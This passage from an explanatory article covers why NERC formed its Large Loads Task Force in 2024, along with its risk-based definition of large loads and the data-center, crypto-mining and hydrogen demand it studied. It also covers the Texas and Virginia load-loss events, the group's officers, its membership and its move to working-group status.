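# The NERC Large Loads Task Force: Why It Was Formed in 2024, Its Mandate, Members and Work Plan

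## NERC, its technical committee and the loads the task force had to study

The Large Loads Task Force was a group of engineers from utilities, grid operators, consultancies and research institutes who studied how very large new electricity customers affect the North American power grid. It started in August 2024 under the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It mainly studied data centers, cryptocurrency mines and plants that make hydrogen from water. It has since become the Large Loads Working Group.

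NERC is a nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces reliability rules for a grid that nearly 400 million people depend on. It focuses on the bulk power system, which consists of the large power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local distribution networks. *NERC Continues Focus on Large Load Interconnections* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes a glossary definition that also includes the control systems that run the plants and lines.

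NERC's binding rules are its Reliability Standards, and violating one can lead to a penalty. In the United States, no standard applies until the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it, and FERC can demand changes. In February 2023, FERC approved two standards on extreme cold and in the same order told NERC to modify one of them, according to NERC's *Joint Reliability and Security Technical Committee and Standards Committee Informational Session* (2024).

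The standards bind only entities registered with NERC, including companies that run power plants, operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand across a region. In 2024, a company that ran a data center had no duty to register. NERC could therefore penalize the utility that supplied a data center but not the company that ran it.

The task force reported to NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, which NERC's board formed in November 2019 to replace three committees on planning, operations and critical infrastructure protection. The committee gathers experts from the industry, looks for ways to reduce new risks and oversees its subgroups. It cannot make binding rules. Anyone may request a new standard, and the committee may write or endorse such a request, but a separate Standards Committee decides whether drafting goes ahead. The committee's groups also write reliability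 guidelines, which are voluntary recommendations of good practice.

### Balance, faults and ride-through

Power grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. Frequency, the rate at which the current alternates, shows whether it does. In North America that rate is 60 times a second, set by thousands of tons of generators spinning in step. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and frequency falls. If a large load (anything that draws power) suddenly disappears, they speed up and frequency rises. Operators hold some generating capacity, called regulation reserve, ready to correct small mismatches within minutes. If frequency moves too far from 60, generators shut themselves off to avoid damage, which can turn a disturbance into a blackout.

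Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through the wires, is more local. When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit, or fault, voltage drops to zero at that spot and sags in the surrounding area until automatic switches cut out the damaged line. In 2024 generators had to "ride through" a fault, meaning stay connected during the sag, for a time that depended on how deep the sag was. Agee Springer of the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), pointed out in October 2024 at NERC's *Welcome To The Large Loads Task Force (LLTF) Kickoff Meeting* (2024) that no such requirement existed for loads.

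Some loads draw more power as voltage falls, so losing a few of them during a fault helps the grid recover. Losing gigawatts of demand at once can instead disturb the grid's frequency (a gigawatt, GW, is a thousand megawatts, MW, or the average draw of roughly 800,000 American homes). On July 22, 2026, many data centers switched to their backup supplies after a line fault in Northern Virginia. The grid lost roughly 3,000 MW of demand and frequency spiked across the eastern half of the continent, according to *Large Load Risk*, a page by Texas RE, one of NERC's six regional partners.

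### The loads, type by type

Heavy industry is the baseline for comparing the other loads. Large size was not new, since an aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts. Springer's chart at NERC's kickoff meeting ranked loads by how long they took to connect, with three years or more counted as long. It placed the historical large loads, mostly industrial plants, toward the slow end, which left planners time to study them. These plants reacted little to the price of power. Many ran on motors with mechanical controls, though the newer electronic motor drives are sensitive to voltage. Some plants had unsteady demand. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel, switches on and off at random and can make nearby lights flicker.

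Most of the new loads draw power through software-controlled electronics, which can change a site's demand far faster than a motor can. The task force's first white paper, *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* (July 2025), describes these loads most fully. An engineer on the staff of Missouri's utility regulator attached it to her testimony in a rate case (Eubanks, 2025, *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.*).

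Conventional data centers, which run banking, shopping and social media, have often drawn under 30 MW each, and their demand varies little. A building takes 12 to 18 months to put up. The white paper compares this with a median of nearly five years to connect a new power plant and up to ten years to build a transmission line. Operators who sell uninterrupted service respond little to electricity prices, and those with the most heavily backed-up sites promise to keep them running more than 99.995% of the time. Voltage disturbances, however, can cause a site to stop drawing power from the grid, because the batteries and generators that protect the servers do so by disconnecting the building. At some sites the controls switch to backup after three voltage disturbances within one minute. A single fault can cause all three, because a utility's equipment automatically re-energizes a faulted line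 to test whether the fault has cleared, and voltage sags again each time it has not.

AI training sites are bigger, and their power demand swings. Meta plans a 2 GW site in Louisiana. During training, thousands of processors compute in step and pause together to exchange results or save a checkpoint, a copy of the progress so far, so the site's demand rises and falls with them. The switch between training and saving can take less than a second. A high-speed recorder on a 50 MW block of a 200 MW site caught demand changing at 1.9 times its reference level per second for about a quarter of a second, a total change of nearly half that level. Demand at xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis can change by 35 to 70 MW or more within a minute as a model starts and stops. One such site is probably tolerable, but the white paper raises more concern about several on the same system.

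Many training sites also have no battery backup for their processors, because an interrupted run can restart from the last checkpoint. Checkpoints limit the owner's losses from a voltage sag but don't help keep the load on the grid.

The behavior of AI inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is less settled. Inference runs on similar processors, and some companies expect it to use more power than training. The white paper reports none of training's rapid ramps in current inference methods. A month later, NERC's *Large Loads Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) listed inference, along with training and arc furnaces, among the normal processes that cause rapid changes in demand. The white paper includes measurements for training but none for inference, so its evidence that inference lacks rapid ramps is thin.

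Developers of both kinds of AI site want a connection within months or a year or two. The sites' sensitivity to power prices is hard to estimate, and Springer expected it to vary from site to site. Computing companies can also move work to another building when power prices or emissions change, so a grid operator may see demand fall in one place and rise in another without knowing why.

Cryptocurrency mines react most to price. A mine is a hall of specialized machines that earn digital currency by solving mathematical puzzles, and it makes money only while the currency is worth more than the electricity used to earn it. Its demand is normally steady, but the owner can switch it off in less than a minute when power becomes expensive, and the interruption affects few customers. ERCOT tracked 23 large flexible loads, many of them mines, from September 2023 to February 2024. In five-minute intervals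 when the price was above $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the most responsive loads had cut their demand over 99% of the time and the least responsive 44.5% of the time. Sites between these extremes are harder to forecast than those at either end.

Demand from cryptocurrency mines can also change for reasons unrelated to price. At one mine in North America, a telecommunications failure disrupted the controls, and demand began to oscillate by about 25 MW. The operator told the mine to cut back, and it shed 298 MW in 25 seconds. Mines are also sensitive to voltage. Together with oil and gas sites, they accounted for most of the load that ERCOT lost during faults.

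David Ball, who ran energy delivery at American Electric Power, the largest owner of transmission lines on the continent, showed NERC's kickoff meeting the metered demand of a mine and a data-services customer through March 22, 2024, on scales that ran to 200 MW. A utility has to plan for the two businesses differently even where their connections are alike. Ball feared that several sites would cycle their demand, on purpose or by accident, and start an oscillation that operators could not trace before parts of the grid disconnected themselves. He also thought that enough customers with constant demand in one area could flatten the daily rise and fall that operators plan around.

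The industry had the least experience with hydrogen plants. An electrolyzer splits water into hydrogen and oxygen and typically draws 5 to 10 MW. A plant combines many of them, and developers had projects that could reach several gigawatts. ERCOT classed most hydrogen plants as slower to connect, closer to traditional industry than to data centers, and expected their response to price to vary. Surveys found that power electronics made up over 85% of a plant's load, so plants may have the same weakness in a voltage sag, though this is an inference from the equipment. The white paper gives measured ramps for data centers, a mine and an arc furnace, but not for an electrolyzer.

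### Why hydrogen was on the list

ERCOT's forecasts explain why a technology with so little record stood beside data centers. Morris (2024), in *Planning and Interconnection of Large Loads*, gave its projection of the summer peak in October 2024, two weeks after the task force first met:

| Load type | 2024 (GW) | 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing base | 82.2 | 90.3 |
| Data centers | 1.3 | 29.6 |
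| Hydrogen and other industry | 0.4 | 21.2 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Oil and gas | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Total | 86.0 | 148.0 |

Hydrogen and other industry made up a third of the expected growth. The table combines the two, so hydrogen's share is unknown. The projection was deliberately generous because a 2023 Texas law required ERCOT to count load that transmission companies thought likely. Earlier rules counted only customers with signed agreements.

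Projected hydrogen load has since shrunk. ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026) compiles what transmission companies reported in spring 2026 for sites of 75 MW and above. Industrial load, including hydrogen, came to 0.65 GW for 2026 and 1.08 GW for 2027, compared with 2.9 GW and 10.4 GW in the October 2024 figures. The data center figure for 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 187 GW.

The 187 GW is the total that customers have requested, not a forecast. *Historical and Modern Large Loads*, by the Energy Systems Integration Group, a technical association, notes that utilities receive applications for far more projects than are likely to be built. ERCOT's news release (2026) gives a preliminary forecast, based on these reports, of 367,790 MW for 2032, compared with a record peak of 85,508 MW. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT's chief executive expected less growth than this, and the following month ERCOT filed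 its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). Near-term figures are lower even for data centers, with 7.4 GW reported for 2026 compared with 13.5 GW in the 2024 projection. The reports and the projection measure different things, but their figures for industrial load in 2027 differ by a factor of nearly ten. Based on the Texas figures, the task force had good reason to study hydrogen in 2024 but much less by 2026.

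### A definition without a number

Because these loads differ so much, the task force defined "large" by the risk a load poses rather than by its size. Its white paper applies the term to any commercial or industrial facility, or group of facilities on one site, that "can pose reliability risks to the BPS" (the bulk power system). The risk may come from how much power the site uses, how it operates or another factor. Its examples include data centers, electrolyzers and ordinary factories.

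ERCOT's threshold for a large load is 75 MW, the size at which the local transmission company typically has to build new facilities to serve the full load. The threshold therefore reflects the need for construction more than the load's behavior. A 60 MW AI training hall on a weak stretch of line falls below it, but meets the task force's definition if its swings in demand upset the voltage nearby. A 90 MW factory with steady demand on a strong part of the grid exceeds ERCOT's threshold but might not meet the task force's definition. For a new load that shares a site with a power plant, ERCOT's interim process started at 20 MW. New York's operator studies loads from 10 MW if they connect at 115 kilovolts or more, and from 80 MW if they connect at a lower voltage.

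In an informal survey in November 2024, most of the task force members who answered put the threshold for a "large" load above 50 MW, and 75 MW was the most common single figure. The white paper argues that a single threshold would encourage developers to build just below it. Defining large loads by risk avoids this problem and leaves room for types of load that nobody has built yet. NERC repeated the risk-based definition in an alert to the industry in September 2025.

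The task force defined a large load as one that might endanger the grid, so nobody can apply the definition without first deciding whether a load poses that risk, which is what the task force had to find out. A study group can work with such a definition, but a regulator can't use it to fine someone, and a developer with a site plan needs to know beforehand whether the rules will apply. The white paper was written with the expectation that later users would adapt the wording, and NERC's draft rules of 2026 went back to sizes in megawatts, for computing sites only.

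The definition also applies to one site at a time. In the Virginia load loss of July 2024, NERC counted roughly 60 data centers of 2 to 85 megavolt-amperes each (about the same in megawatts for such sites). Few of these would have concerned a planner on its own, and the harm came from their shared reaction to one fault. The New York State Reliability Council's *Large Load Working Group (“LLWG”) Work Scope* adopts the task force's definition but adds a separate item for smaller loads that disconnect together.

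## Why the committee set up the task force in 2024

NERC was already planning the task force when about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid in July 2024. On June 27, its engineering staff had presented the group's scope to the Reliability Issues Steering Committee, whose list of risks guides the technical committee's priorities. The Virginia event made the work more urgent. NERC also had forecasts of fast demand growth, and Texas had three years of records on large loads that disappeared or changed suddenly.

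### From the June briefing to the October meeting

Large loads were a small part of the committee's business in early June 2024. The committee met on June 11 and 12, with the second day's session at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. The agenda in NERC's *Reliability and Security Technical Committee Informational Session* (2024) covers security threats, new rules for solar and wind plants, and a study of power transfers between regions, but has no item on large loads. NERC's *July 2024 RSTC Newsletter* (2024) lists four priorities: energy assurance, solar plants and other generators that connect through electronics, small generators on local networks, and supply chain security. The steering committee saw the task force's scope two weeks after the Seattle meeting.

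The Virginia event followed in July. The scope is dated August, and NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* also gives August as the month the task force was formed. The group first met on October 8.

It is unclear how the committee approved the scope in August, because it had no regular meeting between June and September. Members may have voted by email, but no record of an August vote has turned up. The July newsletter does not mention the task force, and neither does NERC's *November 2024 RSTC Newsletter* (2024), which covers the meeting of September 11 and 12. According to minutes from Texas RE, members did discuss in September how much data centers and electric vehicles might add to demand. The November newsletter repeats the same four priorities a month after the task force's first meeting, so the committee evidently took up work that was not on its list.

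Some later NERC presentations give a different order. McCurry (2026), in *Expert Panel on Large Load Tools and Efforts*, dates the formation of the task force to October 2024, after the Virginia event. The task force first met that month, which probably explains the date. The same timeline dates the release of NERC's review of the Virginia event to July 2025, which cannot be right because NERC's chief engineer had already described the review to FERC in April 2025 and dated it January 8. A table in a NERC action plan appears to show the task force's work starting in the second quarter of 2024, which is before the Virginia event and fits the June briefing.

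### Forecasts of demand

The scope cited *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*, a 2023 report by the consulting firm Grid Strategies. John Wilson and Zach Zimmerman of the firm brought early figures from their 2024 update to NERC's kickoff meeting. They had added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file each year. The forecast five-year growth in national peak demand had risen from 2.8% in the 2022 filings to 8.1%, or 66 GW by 2029, in the 2024 filings.

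Ten planning areas accounted for all of the increase, and the combined forecast for the rest fell slightly. Between the 2022 and 2024 filings, the forecast for the summer of 2029 rose by 12.3 GW at PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, and by 6.2 GW, or 38%, at Georgia Power. Most utilities can manage growth of 8.1%, the national figure, but a few faced far more than that in the time it takes to build a transmission line.

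The forecasts were also uncertain, and Wilson and Zimmerman gave reasons why they could be too high or too low. Estimates of data center growth by 2030 ranged from 15 to 60 GW. Duke Energy counted only 40% to 70% of the expected demand from each very large project, in case developers canceled some or had applied in several places. American Electric Power's Ohio utility had accepted 4.4 GW of new data centers and then stopped taking applications after receiving requests for 30 GW. ERCOT's forecast of 88.1 GW for 2029, however, left out about 15 GW of large loads that already had contracts.

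NERC's forecast also rose. Lauby (2025), in *NERC Activities and Plans to Address Reliability Impacts from Large Load Integration*, told FERC that NERC's 2024 assessment forecast summer peak demand to grow by 132 GW over ten years, up from just over 80 GW in the previous year's assessment. Forecast growth in winter peak demand rose from almost 92 GW to 149 GW. ERCOT's 2026 forecast for 2032, which it has proposed to lower, is more than four times its 2024 forecast for 2029.

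These forecasts gave NERC a reason to look at large loads soon, but they covered only the amount of demand, and growth in any kind of load can leave a grid short of power plants. The case for studying data centers and cryptocurrency mines separately was based on how these loads had behaved once connected, and most of that evidence came from Texas.

### Load losses in Texas

At the kickoff meeting, Agee Springer of ERCOT presented 13 events to NERC's new task force. In each, between November 2020 and October 2023, voltage sagged and a large amount of load dropped off the grid or cut its consumption. Eight were on the Texas coast, four in West Texas and one around Dallas. One of these local voltage problems affected the whole Texas grid, raising its frequency to 60.235 Hz, and the frequency took more than ten minutes to return to normal.

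The events involved several types of load, not all of them new. In March 2022 ERCOT began a special process for large loads proposed for connection within two years, and most of the recent mines and data centers came through it, but four of the 13 events happened before then. Factories with electronic motor drives have the same weakness. The Texas record therefore shows a weakness of modern electronic equipment in general, which large computing sites made worse by concentrating so much of it in one place.

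Losses of this kind continued after the period Springer's list covers. From November 2023 to January 2025, Texas had 25 events in which cryptocurrency mines dropped between 100 and 400 MW, according to Lauby.

Springer also worried about losing a single large site. ERCOT was routinely receiving requests above 1 GW, some as large as 4 GW, and many developers proposed only one grid connection. At such a site, one broken component could disconnect the entire load even without a voltage sag.

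### Swings in demand and the 255 intervals

Some Texas loads caused trouble just by responding to prices. ERCOT's dispatch system sends generators output instructions every five minutes, but most large loads don't participate in it. When a cryptocurrency mine starts or stops between two instructions, regulation reserve has to cover the difference.

To see how often these changes might exceed the regulation it had bought, ERCOT calculated how much the total consumption of its large flexible loads changed from one five-minute reading to the next. It ignored changes under 20 MW and compared the rest with the regulation bought for that interval, using extra generation when the loads went up and reduced generation when they went down. In the 12 months to February 2024, the change was larger than the regulation in 255 intervals and at least half as large in another 969.

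The 255 intervals are about a quarter of one percent of the roughly 105,000 in a year. ERCOT also warns in its slides that the reserve did not necessarily run out in all of them, since other customers may have cut their demand just as the mines raised theirs, or wind generation may have risen. The count measures only how often large loads could have used up the reserve by themselves.

Some hours were worse than the average, however. Between 9 and 10 p.m. in August 2023, large loads sometimes increased their demand by four times the amount of regulation ERCOT had bought. ERCOT also projected that if every large load with approved studies connected and behaved like the existing ones, changes of more than 400 MW in five minutes could become routine and a few could exceed 2,000 MW. ERCOT could buy more regulation, but customers would have to pay for it, and the generators set aside to provide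 it would not be available to meet ordinary demand when supply was tight.

Large loads did not always respond to prices in the way the grid needed. On eight days in the summer of 2023, at least 300 MW of large load switched on within 15 minutes while prices were above $250 per megawatt-hour and reserves were falling. On September 6, 2023, during a grid emergency, market rules were partly to blame. Some large loads had sold ERCOT a commitment to shut down on request from 7 p.m., which required them to be running by then. They began starting up at about 6:30, as solar output was fading, which reduced the reserves ERCOT was trying to protect by roughly 150 MW.

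### The Virginia event of July 2024

The Virginia event, which was unrelated to prices, began with a fault on a 230-kilovolt line. The utility's equipment cleared the fault normally. According to Lauby's notes for FERC, which summarize NERC's review of the incident, automatic attempts to re-energize a line typically produce three faults within a minute, and three voltage sags were enough to move many data centers in the area to backup power.

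The grid lost 1,551 MW of demand, all of it from data centers, across 25 to 30 substations in Loudoun County. Frequency across the eastern grid rose to 60.047 Hz. Local voltage also rose, because lines lose less voltage when they carry less current, but it stayed within 10% of normal. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support voltage when demand is heavy. The data centers did not return to the grid immediately.

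The one line was the only part of the grid that had failed, and the data centers' controls had apparently worked as their owners intended. The loss happened because many owners had chosen similar settings, which no planner had a reason to know about. For NERC this was a different problem from a faulty power plant, because there was no single piece of equipment to repair and no registered company to instruct.

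### The same loss on two grids

The Virginia and Texas events were of similar size, but they moved frequency by very different amounts. ERCOT's chart of load losses has a scale that ends at 1,800 MW, which puts an upper limit on the Texas figure. If both grids are assumed to have started at exactly 60 Hz, the comparison is as follows:

| | Virginia, July 2024 | Texas event with the 60.235 Hz peak |
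|---|---|---|
| Load lost | 1,551 MW | at most 1,800 MW |
| Rise in frequency | 0.047 Hz | 0.235 Hz |
| Load lost per 0.01 Hz of rise | 330 MW | at most 77 MW |

A megawatt lost in Texas therefore moved frequency at least four times as far as one lost in Virginia. Real grids are rarely at exactly 60 Hz, and a small error in the starting frequency matters most for Virginia, where the rise was so small. If the eastern grid had started 0.02 Hz low and the Texas grid 0.02 Hz high, the figures would be closer, at about 231 MW for the eastern grid and at most 84 MW for Texas, but Texas would still be almost three times as sensitive.

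The difference comes mostly from the size of the grids. When load disappears, all the generators on a grid share the surplus, so each one speeds up less if there are more of them. Demand in Texas has peaked at 85.5 GW, while demand in PJM, just one of several operators on the eastern grid, has peaked above 150 GW. Texas also has only about 1.2 GW of links to other grids, so it cannot export much surplus.

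The speed of a load loss matters as well as its size. On May 16, 2024, thunderstorms in Houston cut off about 4,100 MW of load, far more than the Virginia data centers dropped, and NERC reported that the bulk power system stayed stable. But the Houston loss was spread over an hour as the storm damaged lines, which gave operators and generators time to adjust. The data centers dropped their load together in response to the same few voltage sags.

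### What NERC could not yet tell, and the events that followed

In October 2024, NERC could only partly explain the Virginia event. At the kickoff meeting, Rich Bauer, who analyzed the event for NERC, presented a chart in which he attributed part of the loss to the data centers' power supplies and batteries and labeled another part "Something Else Happened." NERC was still collecting high-speed measurements and asking the data centers' owners what their equipment had done.

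A rule written before anyone understood the Virginia event could have missed its cause. ERCOT had drafted a ride-through rule for large loads and then withdrawn it. The draft set a minimum time to stay connected for each depth of voltage sag, such as 0.15 seconds when voltage fell below half of normal and 2 seconds when it fell to between 80% and 90%. Its table had no entry for repeated sags, which the Virginia controls counted.

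Planners also could not calculate how many data centers a fault on a given line would disconnect, or how large a loss the grid could withstand. They test a grid by simulating faults on a computer, which works only if the models of the loads behave like the real loads. NERC lacked such models for large loads, and Lauby's first conclusion from the Virginia event was that it needed them.

There was little evidence on some of the loads the task force was meant to cover. The Texas records came mainly from mines and industry. On AI, attendees at the kickoff meeting heard only that some utilities were starting to see data center demand change in less than a second. They saw no operating data from hydrogen plants.

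When the committee set up the task force in 2024, the eastern grid had seen one such event, and the 0.047 Hz rise in frequency was harmless. Another followed in February 2025, when data centers in Loudoun and Fairfax counties dropped 1,800 MW of load. NERC has since counted multiple unexpected losses of more than 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025.

The largest loss came on July 22, 2026, again in Northern Virginia. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, put it at 3.8 GW, and PJM called it the largest of its kind in its history. Texas RE put it at roughly 3 GW, still almost twice the 2024 loss. If frequency had responded in the same proportion as in 2024, a 3.8 GW loss would have raised it by about 0.12 Hz on the eastern grid. In Texas, the same loss would have raised it by about half a hertz or more. These figures are rough because generators do not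 respond in strict proportion, but they suggest that NERC was right to worry about these events growing larger. By August 2026, PJM was considering its own ride-through requirements.

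## The mandate, the officers and who could take part

The task force studied large loads across North America but could not set any requirements, unlike grid operators such as PJM and ERCOT, which can set connection requirements for customers in their own regions. Its scope document of August 2024 set out two phases of work and an expected life of one to two years.

In the first phase, the group was to define large loads, survey the industry, describe and rank the risks, and hold a workshop. In the second, it was to assess whether existing engineering practices and Reliability Standards were adequate for those risks, propose mitigations and write guidance. NERC's *Large Loads Task Force (LLTF) Work Plan* organized these tasks into two white papers and a reliability guideline. The first paper was to follow NERC's general framework for new risks, in which experts identify a risk, validate it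 and prioritize it. Studying the risks first made the group less likely to recommend a remedy before it understood the problem, but it also put the guidance near the end of the group's expected life.

The task force could not write Reliability Standards, register companies or compel anyone to hand over data. The last limit affected its research most directly, because a data center's owner could refuse a request for the settings at which its equipment switched to backup power. In slides for FERC, NERC (2025) recommended that grid operators and planners collect data from the developers, owners and operators of each large load connecting to their systems. A utility has more leverage to get data than a study group does, because the customer needs the utility to connect it to the grid.

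The committee also had to approve whatever the group produced. It approved the second white paper on March 11, 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026). A week later the Standards Committee accepted a request for binding standards on computational loads and appointed a separate team to draft them.

### Officers and decisions

Matthew Veith, director of real-time reliability engineering at American Electric Power (AEP), chaired the task force. Agee Springer, who managed grid connections at ERCOT, was vice chair. As sponsor, Vinit Gupta, vice president of operations at the transmission company ITC Holdings, linked the group to the committee. He held one of the committee's two seats for investor-owned utilities, according to NERC's *Reliability and Security Technical Committee Roster (RSTC) 2024*.

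The scope required officers to come from sectors 1 to 12 of NERC's membership. These sectors include large electricity customers as well as utilities, generators and grid operators, so a data center company could have supplied an officer. However, all three officers worked for organizations that already had to obey NERC's standards.

NERC staff supported the officers. Marilyn Jayachandran, who managed system analytics and modeling at NERC, presented the work plan at the first meeting. NERC changed its staff leads for the group in early 2025, and the later work plan lists Jack Gibfried, a modeling engineer, and Evan Mickelson.

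Meetings were open, and observers could help with drafting. The officers led the group toward consensus. Anyone who still disagreed could have a minority view included in an addendum, so the committee could see the objections when it reviewed a document. The main text would still reflect what the officers judged to be the consensus.

The published roster names only the officers and gives the membership as "Open". In a meeting notice, NERC (2025) announced that the task force would vote on its first white paper in an online meeting on June 18, 2025, but it is unclear who could vote.

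### Who took part

Utilities and grid operators did much of the visible work. The slides for NERC's *July LLTF Meeting* (2025) list Tyler Springer of AEP, Patrick Gravois of ERCOT and Gibfried of NERC as the presenters of the second white paper. The chair, the vice chair and the staff leads came from the same three organizations.

Utilities also supplied much of the practical experience. At a workshop in June 2025, Dominion Energy, which serves much of Northern Virginia, described data centers on its system that had switched to backup power without warning. AEP proposed that planners allow for variation in demand in the automatic schemes that disconnect customers when frequency falls dangerously low. A scheme might be designed to shed 300 MW by disconnecting a data center, for example, but shed only 50 MW if the site's demand has already dropped.

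People outside the utilities could join too. NERC (2025) gave Mickelson's address in its July 2025 quarterly update for anyone wanting to take part, and invited the public to a workshop on July 24 where the audience could comment on possible mitigations. The first white paper received more than 400 comments and the second about 350. These totals show wide interest, but they don't show how many comments came from the companies that owned the loads.

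Taking part in the drafting took a lot of time. The subgroup for the second paper met for about three hours almost every weekday from July 14. By the July 24 meeting, it had dealt with about 140 of the 350 comments in at most 27 hours of meetings. At that pace, all 350 would take nearly 70 hours.

Data center and cryptocurrency mining companies are easier to find in NERC's later events. NERC planned a discussion with data center representatives at a technical session in Calgary in August 2025. Slides from a February 24, 2026 conference (NERC, 2026) list speakers from Google, the mining companies Core Scientific and MARA, and Eaton, which makes backup power equipment. One presentation described sites that would stay connected as much as possible and resume drawing power quickly after a short interruption. That design would address part of the Virginia problem, because the data centers there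 had been slow to return to grid power.

By the time of that conference, the first white paper had been out for seven months and the second was about two weeks from approval. In the summer of 2025, NERC still said it wanted to expand its contact with the large loads industry, through trade organizations and direct approaches to companies. The load owners therefore seem to have become involved later than the utilities, at least in public, though companies missing from the speaker lists could have attended meetings or sent comments. No hydrogen company has turned up among the named speakers, although hydrogen plants were part of the group's subject from the start.

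A later group in the western states had a similar imbalance. The Western Interconnection Regional Advisory Body (WIRAB), which advises on grid reliability, convened an industry group to write a template for large-load connection requirements. WIRAB (2026) counted 97 registered participants in June 2026, of whom about one came from a large-load or data center company. About 20 more were consultants, developers, technology suppliers, law firms and others, some of whom may have worked for such companies.

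### What open membership could achieve

The main argument for open membership was that the task force needed information it could not demand. A closed group of utilities would have known what happened on the grid side of a connection but much less about the equipment inside the building. Texas RE's *Emerging Large Loads Conference* reports that conference participants also emphasized early engagement and openness in sharing data.

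Before the task force began its analysis, AEP, the chair's employer, already favored formal registration of large loads. At the first meeting, AEP's David Ball listed four measures in order of urgency, according to NERC's *LLTF Kickoff Meeting* (2024). The first was registration, with a record of each site's owner, operator and current business. The others were, in order, tools for studying a load before connecting it, tools for tracing oscillations as they happened, and proof that the customer's control systems were isolated from the utility's.

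Springer presented two ways to deal with loads that dropped off during faults. Customers could face a ride-through standard, or planners could strengthen the grid so that voltage sags were shallower and affected fewer sites. The first option puts much of the cost on the customer, and Springer warned that it would be technically difficult. The second requires new transmission equipment, and he said it would also need better models of large loads. He listed who should pay for grid upgrades as an open question.

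We found no published complaint that utilities dominated the task force and no evidence that the officers suppressed a minority view. The vice chair put both options to the group, including the one that would place more of the burden on the grid. Customers could challenge the findings through open meetings and addenda, but these did not guarantee that customers would be present when the group wrote the findings.

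### Groups with similar names

Several organizations were working on the same loads. Some were bodies the task force had to coordinate with, and others are easy to confuse with it:

| Group | Initials | Work |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's Large Loads Task Force, later Working Group | LLTF, then LLWG | Reliability risks and voluntary guidance across North America |
| ERCOT's Large Flexible Load Task Force | LFLTF | Customers in Texas that can vary their demand |
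| ERCOT's Large Load Working Group | LLWG | Connection, operations and market policy in Texas |
| New York State Reliability Council's Large Load Working Group | LLWG | Reliability risks and possible rule changes in New York |
| Energy Systems Integration Group's Large Loads Task Force | LLTF | Research and recommended practice for grids and markets |

ERCOT's flexible load group was meeting in April 2022, more than two years before NERC's group existed. ERCOT's *Large Load Working Group (LLWG) Charter* (2025) is the basis for a broader group, which reports to ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee and comments on proposed changes to market rules. The New York group can propose changes to the state council's rules, and NYSRC's *LLWG Scope of Work* (2026) reproduces material from the NERC scope for the group's members to consider. The western region's risk assessment covered only that region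 and was separate from the advisory group that counted its participants in 2026.

The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) causes the most confusion because it gave its own task force the same name. It launched that task force on December 17, 2024, ten weeks after NERC's first met. The US Energy Department and Meta helped fund it, according to ESIG's *Large Load Task Force Kick-off Webinar* (2024). Only employees of ESIG's member organizations could take part, although the final reports would be public. The group still sought out large-load developers and operators and planned to interview them about their sites' size, location, flexibility and electrical equipment.

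While NERC's group looked for risks, ESIG started by asking whether large loads were good, bad or neutral for a grid's ability to meet demand. For instance, if a new data center led someone to build a power plant, and the data center then cut its own consumption when supply ran short, other customers could be better off. ESIG's task force covered electricity markets as well as engineering, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led related work on contracts and the prices customers pay.

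The two efforts drew on some of the same organizations. An ERCOT manager opened ESIG's webinar, and NERC planned to coordinate with ESIG and the Electric Power Research Institute, which led ESIG's work on modeling. *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (Matevosyan and Mai, 2026) presented ESIG's work with Energy Department support. According to ESIG's summary of the report, participants included data center operators, and insufficient data for planning studies was a problem in every area the group examined. Evidently, closer contact with the industry and money from one of its largest companies had not solved that problem.

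### The Board's resolution and the action plan

NERC's Board and staff could take up questions outside the task force's mandate. In early 2025 the Member Representatives Committee, which represents NERC's members, sent written input on large loads and hosted a technical panel at the Board's February meeting. That month the Board passed a resolution directing staff to develop an action plan to complement the task force's work.

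The plan kept the task force and added meetings with industry, an analysis of registration, and other work on modeling, outreach and incidents. The registration analysis had three parts:

- whether NERC had a legal basis for registering large users of the bulk power system;
- whether load-serving entities, the companies that supply electricity to customers, should be accountable for how large loads perform;
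- whether NERC could write Reliability Standards for large loads or their suppliers to follow.

Making the utility responsible would avoid registering each data center, but a utility cannot easily control equipment its customer owns. It would need a contract or connection agreement requiring the customer to change the equipment's settings. Registering the customer would let NERC deal with the owner directly, if the law allowed it. The task force could show why someone needed to be responsible, but it had no authority to decide who.

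In NERC's chart, the registration analysis starts in the fourth quarter of 2024, before the Board's resolution. Staff had probably already begun looking at the question. If so, the resolution gave their work formal backing and a place in a wider plan. MRO's *NERC advances large load action plan to address emerging grid challenges* notes that in 2026 NERC proposed registering owners of data centers and mines as "Computational Load Entities". Registration would give NERC the direct authority over load owners that the task force lacked.

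The plan did less about data in the short term. The Load Modeling Working Group, another NERC expert group, was to improve the computer models, and staff were to keep analyzing incidents and contacting companies. These efforts still depended on cooperation from owners who were not registered with NERC.

### From task force to working group

The task force became the Large Loads Working Group sometime between late 2025 and March 2026. Certrec's *NERC Files Comments in Response to FERC’s Large Loads ANOPR* shows that NERC still used the old name when it answered a FERC notice on large loads issued in October 2025. Texas RE was using the new name by March 2026, though a NERC link for a meeting in October 2026 still contained the initials LLTF.

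The task force's purpose barely changed when it became a working group. McCurry's slides of May 2026 give the working group's objective as understanding how emerging large loads affect the reliability of the bulk power system. The group also gained no power to write standards or register companies. Those jobs stayed with the Standards Committee's drafting team and NERC.

The group got more time and more work. Its original two-year limit would have expired in August 2026, but NYSRC (2026) lists meetings on August 20, September 15 and October 1. In June 2026, NERC listed further products from the large loads and load modeling groups, none of them in the task force's original work plan. They include papers on how large loads behave during disturbances and on detailed simulation of their electronics.

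## The three planned deliverables and what they led to

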